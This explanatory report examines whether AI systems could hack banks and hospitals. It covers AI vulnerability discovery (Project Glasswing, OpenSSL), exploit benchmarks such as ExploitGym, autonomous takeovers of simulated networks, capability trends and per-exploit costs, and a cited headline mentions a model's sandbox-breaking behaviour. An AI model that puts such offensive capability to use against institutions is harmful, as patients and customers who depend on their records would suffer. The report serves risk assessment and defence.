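# AI hacking of banks and hospitals: software flaws, safeguards and dependence on digital records

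## What is the argument that AI could hack banks and hospitals?

Banks and hospitals cannot work without their digital records, such as account balances, payment instructions, diagnoses, drug doses and scans. The software on their computers contains flaws, and a few of these give an outsider a way in. For a long time, only a small number of specialists could find the serious flaws, which gave these institutions some protection. According to the vulnerability-discovery argument, AI could remove that protection. If AI systems can find and exploit software flaws faster than people can repair them, institutions that run on such software and depend on digital records could be severely harmed.

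Three events in 2026 brought the argument to public attention. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would keep a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of several of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a letter to the G20's finance ministers in which its chair called cyber risk the most immediate concern about the newest AI models (FSB 2026).

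The argument has five premises:

1. Widely used software holds many serious flaws that nobody has yet found.
2. AI systems can find those flaws and turn them into working break-ins, cheaply and at scale.
3. Discovery outruns repair.
4. Banks and hospitals run this software, and their other safeguards may not stop an intruder.
5. Both depend so heavily on digital records that a successful attack would do severe harm.

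Only the claims about finding and repairing software flaws involve AI. The other claims describe conditions that existed before language models could read code, and criminals were already attacking hospitals and banks under those conditions. In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) accordingly see the main danger as scale, with familiar attacks arriving faster, more often and against many more targets at once.

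### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's data or take control of a machine. Most programming mistakes, such as a button that does nothing when pressed, are not vulnerabilities.

An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. Building one is a separate skill from finding the vulnerability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating the two. A person or a model can recognise that code is unsafe and still be unable to exploit it. "Finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable," said Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, in Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026).

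A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no repair exists. Once the maker learns of it, often through a private report from a researcher, it can write a patch, a software update that repairs the flaw. A patch protects only the systems on which somebody installs it. Known vulnerabilities usually receive a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), explains that the highest scores go to flaws that an outsider without any privileges could exploit easily and with grave effect. Specialists call a flaw critical if it scores 9 or higher. Because the system rates each flaw separately, it can understate the danger of flaws used together. According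 to Epoch AI, two companies that tested Mythos Preview reported that the model had combined several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit.

The exposure window is the time between someone being able to exploit a flaw and the patch being installed on a given system. Suppose an attacker has a working exploit on 1 March, the maker publishes a patch on 20 March and a hospital installs it on 4 May. The hospital's window is 64 days, 19 before the patch was available and 45 after. A 45-day delay would be normal, since large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days over a round of patching, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. They need the time to test an update before installing it on live systems. AI can lengthen the window by helping attackers exploit flaws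 sooner, and organisations can shorten it by installing patches faster.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model with the tools and permissions to plan and act over many steps. For example, it can run a program, read the error message, change its approach and try again. Aldasoro and colleagues think such agents are unusually well suited to attacking computers, because each stage of an attack produces logs, errors and other text that a model can use to check immediately whether a step has worked. Defenders' tools can learn from the same text.

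### How a flaw becomes harm

To cause harm through a software flaw, someone has to find it, build an exploit and use the exploit to enter a machine within reach. That machine seldom holds the valuable records, so the intruder moves through the network from system to system, which specialists call lateral movement. Finally, the intruder copies, changes, locks or deletes something that matters. Security guidance divides these stages in slightly different ways. The leaflet *What you can do to combat cyber attacks* lists four (survey, delivery, breach and affect), with controls for each.

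Defenders can stop an attack at any stage. If the software's maker finds the flaw first and customers install the patch, the exploit won't work. AI companies can train their models to refuse to write exploits and can block users who keep asking. This fails with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone who runs a copy can remove the refusals. An institution can make entry harder by taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there and by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It can make movement harder through segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part does not open the rest, and by having staff or software watch for odd behaviour. Backup copies and rehearsed plans for restoring them can limit the damage. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told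 leaders that "breaches will occur" and that preparation lets an organisation contain them before they grow into a crisis.

People disagree about how reassuring all these layers are. Aldasoro and colleagues stress that a defender must protect every system continuously while an attacker needs only one way in. That is true of entry, but the odds can then shift towards the defender, because the intruder has to take several more steps and a mistake at any of them may reveal the attack. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and the chances are independent, the intruder completes all four undetected only about 41 per cent of the time. But assuming independence favours the defender, since one stolen administrator's password can defeat several barriers together. An attacker with cheap AI agents can also try many places, be caught in many of them and still succeed in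 one. According to the leaflet, detection and removal become much harder once an attacker has full access.

Many intrusions need no software flaw, for example when someone gives away a password or an intruder buys one. CERT-EU cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that exploits were the most common starting point of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, at 32 per cent, so about two thirds began in some other way. Patching every flaw would not close those other routes, and AI that was much better at finding flaws would not make them easier to use.

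Security specialists classify the damage by what the owner loses: confidentiality (records stay private), integrity (records stay correct) or availability (people can reach records when they need them). A thief who copies patient files breaches confidentiality, but care continues. Ransomware, malicious software that locks data to extort payment, attacks availability, and its operators often copy the data first. Altering an account balance or a patient's recorded blood group damages integrity. This may be the hardest kind of damage to notice, because the system appears to be working and staff continue to trust it.

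### Why banks and hospitals share flaws

Banks and hospitals rely on much of the same software because each writes only a small part of what it runs. Both buy operating systems from the same few makers or use Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and both rent storage and computing power from the same cloud companies. They also buy programs that suppliers build partly from open-source components, which are pieces of code that anyone may inspect and reuse and that small, often unpaid teams maintain. A hospital may depend on a component that no one on its staff has heard of. One such component is cURL, a 30-year-old tool for transferring data, which Michigan Public notes is widely used in internet-connected products, including cars and medical devices.

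Some programming languages also make the same type of error likely in thousands of unrelated programs, because they leave programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand. A model that has learned to recognise that type of error can look for it in all those programs.

When many institutions use the same weak component, an attacker can target all of them within a short time and disrupt the whole sector, rather than causing a string of separate incidents. Adrian and colleagues make this risk the centre of their case about finance. *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, from Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, warns of rapid, coordinated outages that affect patients over a wide area. A region can send ambulances elsewhere when one hospital's computers fail, but it has far fewer options if neighbouring hospitals fail at the same time.

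Sharing software components also weakens the incentive to look for flaws. A firm that searches a shared component pays the whole cost, while the other users get most of the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to search too little. CERT-EU makes a similar point about software makers, whom the market rewarded for shipping early while customers suffered the consequences of the flaws. It calls the accumulated result "security debt".

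However, one patch to a shared component can repair it for everybody, and much bank and hospital software is not shared. Adrian and colleagues count AI's more limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor. But they also point out that the small vendors who supply custom-built programs can be slow to patch them, and that advanced models can work through old code in specialised languages that few human attackers understand. Obscurity therefore probably protects such code less than it used to.

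### What evidence bears on each premise

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so evidence for the first premise has to be indirect. The strongest evidence comes from old, heavily reviewed programs. If a new tool finds serious flaws in one that earlier searches missed, less carefully checked software presumably has more. Anthropic's findings in Project Glasswing are an example. It would be evidence against the premise if better and better tools found fewer and fewer flaws in the same code. Totals of published CVEs are weak evidence for or against it because, as Aldasoro and colleagues caution, they also rise with the size of the software industry and the number of people searching.

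The premise about AI's abilities requires more than a long list of flaws. It also requires evidence that an AI agent can break into a realistic network without hints, at a price criminals could pay, while defenders are trying to stop it. Tests have shown part of this. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, though nobody was on duty to respond to them. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Union's systemic-risk board (ESRB), finds the evidence on discovering flaws consistent but data from real-world use limited. Access matters as much as ability, because a model that only vetted defenders can use poses less danger than a weaker one that anybody can download. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its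 Health Sector Implications* (2026) therefore gives much attention to how soon comparable tools will spread.

Whether discovery outruns repair depends on the rate of each. If researchers confirm 100 serious flaws a month in some body of software and its maintainers repair 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, however quickly any single repair goes. Growing backlogs and longer exposure windows would support the premise that discovery outruns repair. AI would undercut that premise if it sped up the whole path from report to installed patch. Faster code-writing alone would not be enough. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, told NPR that the fix is usually quick and that the time goes on deciding whether a report describes a real problem. Customers also have to keep up with the patches. One hospital IT chief, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s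 Mythos*, expects software changes every night and fully automated testing to handle them.

It is easy to establish that banks and hospitals run vulnerable software by looking at what they buy. It is much harder to learn whether their safeguards would hold, because institutions rarely publish the results of their own security tests. Intrusions that spread from one machine or supplier into core systems support the premise that safeguards would fail, while those that segmentation or alert staff stopped early count against it. A tally of known disasters will make the safeguards look worse than they are, because a hospital that turns away ambulances makes the news and one that isolates an infected laptop in ten minutes does not.

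Ordinary technical faults, with no AI or attacker involved, can show how much institutions depend on digital records. Adrian and colleagues use two examples, a failure of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023, to show that operational problems can spread to core financial markets. Alabdulkarim (2026), writing for the American Hospital Association, treats patient data, clinical systems and connected devices as essential to patient safety. The premise that institutions depend on these records would look weaker if they regularly restored clean records within hours, or if patients did as well during an outage as usual. But the length of the outage matters a great deal, because managing on paper for six hours doesn't show that a ward could do so for three weeks.

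## How many real software flaws have AI systems found?

Within a year, AI systems found about 6,000 flaws that outside specialists judged to be real. If Anthropic's count of its partners' discoveries is right, the total is above 130,000. Both numbers support the premise that widely used software is full of undiscovered flaws. But the two numbers measure different things, and only about a quarter of the flaws in the larger total have so far been rated high or critical.

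### How a model searches code

For years, fuzzing was the main automatic way to look for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous amounts of random or slightly altered input and records whatever makes it crash. It needs no understanding of the program, and it rarely raises a false alarm, because a crash is plain evidence that something is wrong. The better fuzzers also save any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further.

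But a fuzzer can run a faulty line of code many times without meeting the rare conditions that make it fail. If a program misbehaves only when a 32-bit number in its input has a particular value, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it. In FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video, automated tests had run one faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview then found the flaw, which was 16 years old. Some flaws also cause no crash, as when a program accepts a forged identity certificate and keeps running normally.

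A language model works more like a human reviewer, in that it reads the code and reasons about what its programmers assumed. Suppose one part of an appointment program copies a patient's name into a space that holds 100 characters. Its programmer left out a length check because another part of the program already did one. Years later, a colleague adds a second way to enter names and forgets the check. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, but the first now relies on an assumption that is no longer true. A model that reads both pieces can notice the mismatch and then run the program to test whether the flaw is real. Without that test, it may report a flaw in safe code, so the share of false alarms matters much more for AI findings than it did for fuzzing.

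### The first finds, 2024 to early 2026

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a small database program inside most phones and web browsers, in time for its developers to fix it before release. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, but the systems also reported 18 real ones.

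By October 2025, Big Sleep and an AI-assisted version of Google's fuzzing service had found zero-days in well-tested software, according to Popa and Flynn (2025) of Google DeepMind. SecurityWeek reported that Big Sleep's discovery of a critical flaw in SQLite had allowed Google to stop attempts to exploit it.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a great deal of internet traffic, including connections to online banks. On 27 January 2026, its developers announced twelve zero-days (previously unknown flaws), all found by an AI system from the security company AISLE. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's account. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. Several teams, including Google's, had audited the code over more than two decades, and fuzzers (automated testing tools) had run on it for millions of hours of processor time. The developers also accepted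 the AI system's proposed patches for five of the twelve flaws.

The OpenSSL developers had to accept each report before announcing a flaw, so this evidence for the premise about undiscovered flaws doesn't depend on trusting AISLE.

### Project Glasswing

Ten weeks later, Anthropic launched the largest search for software flaws that any AI company has described in public. It gave eleven named organisations access to its model Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven, and none was a hospital or medical supplier. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and in June the company extended the project to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners could use the model to search their own programs and open-source ones,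 with up to $100 million of free use in total.

At the launch in April, Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw would have let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD, but not gain access to records. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws before the announcement.

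By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. ("High" means a score from 7 to 8.9 on the CVSS severity scale.) Anthropic said that most partners had each found hundreds and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic said Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do, but gave no rate. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

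Outsiders cannot check most of these totals, because the partners were searching their own software. Anthropic published better data on its separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4 per cent).

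Of every ten reviewed reports that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, roughly six described serious flaws, three described real but milder ones, and one was wrong. If the reports still waiting for review follow the same pattern, the model would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code across all 6,202 reports.

One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that could have helped a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

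### The totals since May

By November, several totals had been published, and press reports sometimes treated them as measures of the same thing. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported a much higher figure for the Glasswing partners. The security company VulnCheck gives the lowest number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only published CVEs it can trace to Anthropic.

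| Total | What it counts | Who judged the flaws to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 442 | Published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic by 9 November | The organisations that issued the CVEs |
| 6,009 | Open-source findings confirmed by 2 November, out of 6,376 reviewed (Anthropic) | Security firms working with Anthropic |
| 37,966 | All open-source findings by 2 November (Anthropic) | No outside firm yet, for 83 per cent of them |
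| 129,000 | Flaws that Glasswing partners found from April to July (Claims Journal) | Unclear, since the data come from a survey of partners |

The May figure of 10,000 left out flaws rated medium or low, so the partners' 129,000 is not a thirteenfold rise. It is fairer to compare the May figure with the roughly 33,000 flaws rated high or critical by October, which include about 1,000 to 5,000 from other scanning.

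The range for other scanning is wide because Anthropic has given no severity breakdown since May, when reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws from its own open-source work as high or critical. By October, that work had produced 5,500 verified flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls its totals "likely an undercount" because only some partners answered its survey. The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is a guess about partners it did not survey.

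The open-source count is easier to examine. Its rate of valid findings is 94.2 per cent, but Anthropic explains that "valid" includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The rate therefore measures how often the model was right about the code, not how often it found something new or important.

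Duplicates are common. VulnCheck counted 1,654, or 4.4 per cent of all findings, but nobody has yet checked most findings for duplicates. The share is about 23 per cent when measured against the 7,349 entries on Anthropic's public list. A duplicate still describes a real flaw, and some may have been new when the model found them, because other people had time to report the same flaws while the findings waited for review.

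The weakest result comes from cURL, the data-transfer tool. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, which leave more of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that cURL's maintainers had published 34 of the resulting reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore rejected about three quarters of the 25 they had assessed. This is one small sample from an unusually well-checked program, and maintainers may reject a real bug because it poses no security risk. Even so, it is a reason not to apply the 94.2 per cent rate to reports that no specialist has reviewed.

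### A flaw in hospital software

Most of the published findings concern general-purpose software, but when Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model at the start of October 2026, it said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The model was initially available only to a selected group of defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The flaw exposed sensitive data, and Google did not name the software's supplier (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*).

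Withholding the name protects hospitals that still run the faulty version, but it prevents outsiders from judging how many hospitals the flaw affected or how easily someone could have used it. The discovery shows that these tools can find flaws in specialised medical software. Google described a breach of confidentiality and gave no sign that an intruder could have altered records or shut down a hospital's systems.

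### Traces in public records

The faster pace of discovery expected from AI also appears in records that Anthropic doesn't control. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that an average of about seven critical CVEs were published per day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Patch counts for July 2026 rose even more sharply, according to *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Oracle, whose databases many large institutions use, patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update the year before. The US National Vulnerability Database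 had recorded 45,207 flaws of all severities by 27 July, close to its total for all of 2025. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 CVEs for the year by 9 November, which suggests the pace quickened further, unless the two organisations count differently.

Such numbers can also rise because there is more software, and AI now writes much of it, often with flaws. The Hacker News cites the security firm Veracode, which found that roughly 44 per cent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk. Aldasoro and colleagues note that the earlier increase in critical CVEs, around 2022, followed the arrival of AI coding assistants. Some of the rise since April may therefore come from AI creating flaws as well as finding them. But new code cannot explain flaws from the 1990s, and Chrome's code did not grow enough in a year to explain a 39-fold increase in its flaw count.

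Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws, so a larger community of outside researchers would explain little of the increase. Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, attributed the scale and speed of discovery to better AI models and a matching investment, so part of the increase reflects the company's effort. Comparing two single updates also exaggerates the trend if one was unusually small, as the update with 11 fixes may have been.

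Duplicate reports distort these figures less than they distort Anthropic's, because a flaw normally receives a single CVE however many people report it. But a flaw in a shared component can appear in several companies' patch totals, so adding up Oracle's, Microsoft's and Google's numbers would count some flaws more than once.

Severity ratings are less reliable evidence. OpenSSL's developers rated the worst of AISLE's twelve flaws "high", while the US standards institute NIST scored the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". But critical CVEs and total CVEs have both roughly doubled, whereas a tendency to give higher scores would have increased only the critical ones. A real increase in discovery is the more likely explanation, although no one has measured how much of it is due to AI.

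### Were the warnings marketing?

Anthropic had something to gain from alarm about Mythos Preview because it sells access to its models, including a tool that scans companies' code for flaws, and calling a model too dangerous to release can make it seem very capable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He objected that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release, and he rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck began tracking the results because he wondered whether the project was mostly hype.

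The 442 CVEs Garrity traced make up about 0.5 per cent of those published in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. The German site KIberblick compared his analysis with Anthropic's data in *Glasswing* (2026) and concluded that some of his criticism holds, while some rests on a misreading of the numbers. It points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them, those flaws never enter the public list. The 0.5 per cent therefore covers only flaws publicly credited to Anthropic and leaves out most of what its partners may have found.

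The objection is strongest against the idea that Mythos Preview was unique. AISLE's system found the OpenSSL flaws before Anthropic announced the model, and Google has made comparable discoveries with its own system. Aldasoro and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks after Mythos Preview, scored slightly higher on expert-level hacking tasks in British government tests. But similar results from several competing companies make the broader warning more credible, as does the fact that the developers of OpenSSL, OpenBSD and Firefox have repaired flaws that AI found in their code.

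Anthropic has also published unflattering results. By its own count, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws reported to them by November. When it launched another security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, though it presented the new programme as part of the answer.

It is harder to tell whether the company exaggerated the danger. The Star found that the number of exploited flaws in the US government's catalogue had not risen by late July, despite the surge in discoveries. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro told Bloomberg that the figures did not bear out the "doom and gloom prophets". But a successful defensive project would also keep exploitation low, since its purpose is to repair flaws before attackers learn of them. The catalogue also leaves out any exploitation that nobody has noticed.

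## Can AI systems break into networks, or only find flaws?

AI systems can take over simulated company networks without human help. They can also turn some known flaws into working exploits, although the best model failed on more than four fifths of the flaws in a large test published in May 2026. It is much less clear how well they would do against a bank or hospital whose security staff are watching.

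AI hacking can involve finding flaws, building exploits and carrying an intrusion through a whole network. A model can be excellent at finding flaws and poor at intrusions, so researchers test these skills separately.

### Finding flaws

In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could rediscover 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. It found 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Because the flaws were public, the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them, which would make the test easier than a search for unknown flaws.

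Searches of live code avoid that problem. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier search had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

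*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can exploit flaws that have already been found. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 from 161 open-source projects, 185 from a component of the Chrome browser and 193 from the core of Linux. Earlier tests that included exploits had at most 200 tasks. University researchers designed the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose staff are among the co-authors, commented on the design and helped with access to models and some of the experiments.

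For each flaw, the model receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours to build an exploit that gives it unauthorized control. To prove it succeeded, it must provide a secret value that it could not have read without that control. Another AI agent checks the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the model got in through a different, easier flaw.

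Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17.5 per cent), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4 per cent), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux flaws, exploiting 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

These scores come from tests without the standard protections that modern systems use to make flaws harder to exploit. With the protections on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. The AI companies had also switched off their models' safeguards, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The 120-minute time limit, however, probably lowered the scores. Mythos Preview's attempts lasted 102 minutes on average, which suggests that many ran out of time.

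Older tests had become too easy to show such differences. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found no public test of exploit-building hard enough for the model. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits.

Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, did as well as or better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, across its own cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym. Claude Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although the company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

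In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five working attacks that an unreleased research model had built against browsers, operating systems and other widely used software. Each attack combined several steps and needed little or no action by the victim. The task was harder than ExploitGym in one respect, because the model had to find the flaws itself. But we can't calculate a success rate from five successes without knowing how often the model failed.

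### Taking over a network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models on both short tasks and whole simulated networks. In each of the 95 short tasks, a model must find and exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. Aldasoro and colleagues report that, on the hardest of the four levels, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had earlier reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview, so the small gap between the two models does not reliably show which is better. The improvement over time is much clearer, since no model could complete any task at this level before April 2025.

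Short tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attack skills. One range, called "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

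In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. At a real company, an attack that stalled after 22 steps could already have done damage. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

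AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Because these samples are small, a model that succeeded six times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. Even so, a single success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack.

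Those results date from spring 2026. Zorz reported that two OpenAI models have since taken over AISI's hardened range, which had strong security settings but no staff defending it.

Independent testing has not covered every new model before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), AISI took no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out.

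### How quickly are models improving?

AISI tracks progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's short tasks.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

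Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI performs software engineering tasks. Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

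The 4.7-month figure depends little on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure the model's limit.

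AISI's *More compute, more capability* revised the estimates again in July. The earlier estimates came from runs that stopped after 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. That limit cuts off long tasks first and holds back newer models the most, because they make better use of extra computing. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

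When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to roughly three. The time horizon at the frontier rose from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly a projection, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in the spring. The tasks are also self-contained puzzles, so a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean a model could work undetected inside a bank for 14 hours.

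### What does an attack cost?

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack attempt with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. They put the cost at about a fifth of that for other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 for the cheapest models. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper on financial supervision, repeats these figures but cites the same calculation, so it does not independently confirm them.

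The calculation assumes that an attack uses about 100 million tokens, which is also the most that AISI allowed for one attempt on its ranges. The estimates therefore give the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If Mythos Preview succeeds six times in ten, each success costs about $8,300 to $16,700. A model that costs $50 to $100 per attempt would cost the same per success if it succeeded six times in a thousand. But if the cheaper model cannot perform one of the necessary steps, every attempt will fail.

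In ExploitGym, the cost of an attempt can be a misleading guide to the cost of a working exploit. The last column below divides the cost of all 898 attempts by the number of working exploits, using Wang and colleagues' estimates of each model's average cost per attempt.

| Model | Working exploits | Average cost per attempt | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | about $260 |
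| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | about $440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | about $670 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $6.39 | about $1,430 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per exploit. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, cost less than a fifth as much to run but more than five times as much per exploit. The figures for models with only a few successes are rough. Even so, someone who wanted exploits would have done better to pay for the stronger model, if its maker allowed that use. The maker's permission matters less as open-weight models improve. Crisanto and colleagues note that in July AISI estimated the best of these were only four to seven months behind.

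Prices are also falling. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those rates, 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on the mix of reading and writing. By November, the July estimate for Mythos Preview was therefore too high for its successor.

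### Would it work on a real bank or hospital?

After its spring tests, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A small hospital with few security staff may resemble AISI's test networks more closely than a large bank does.

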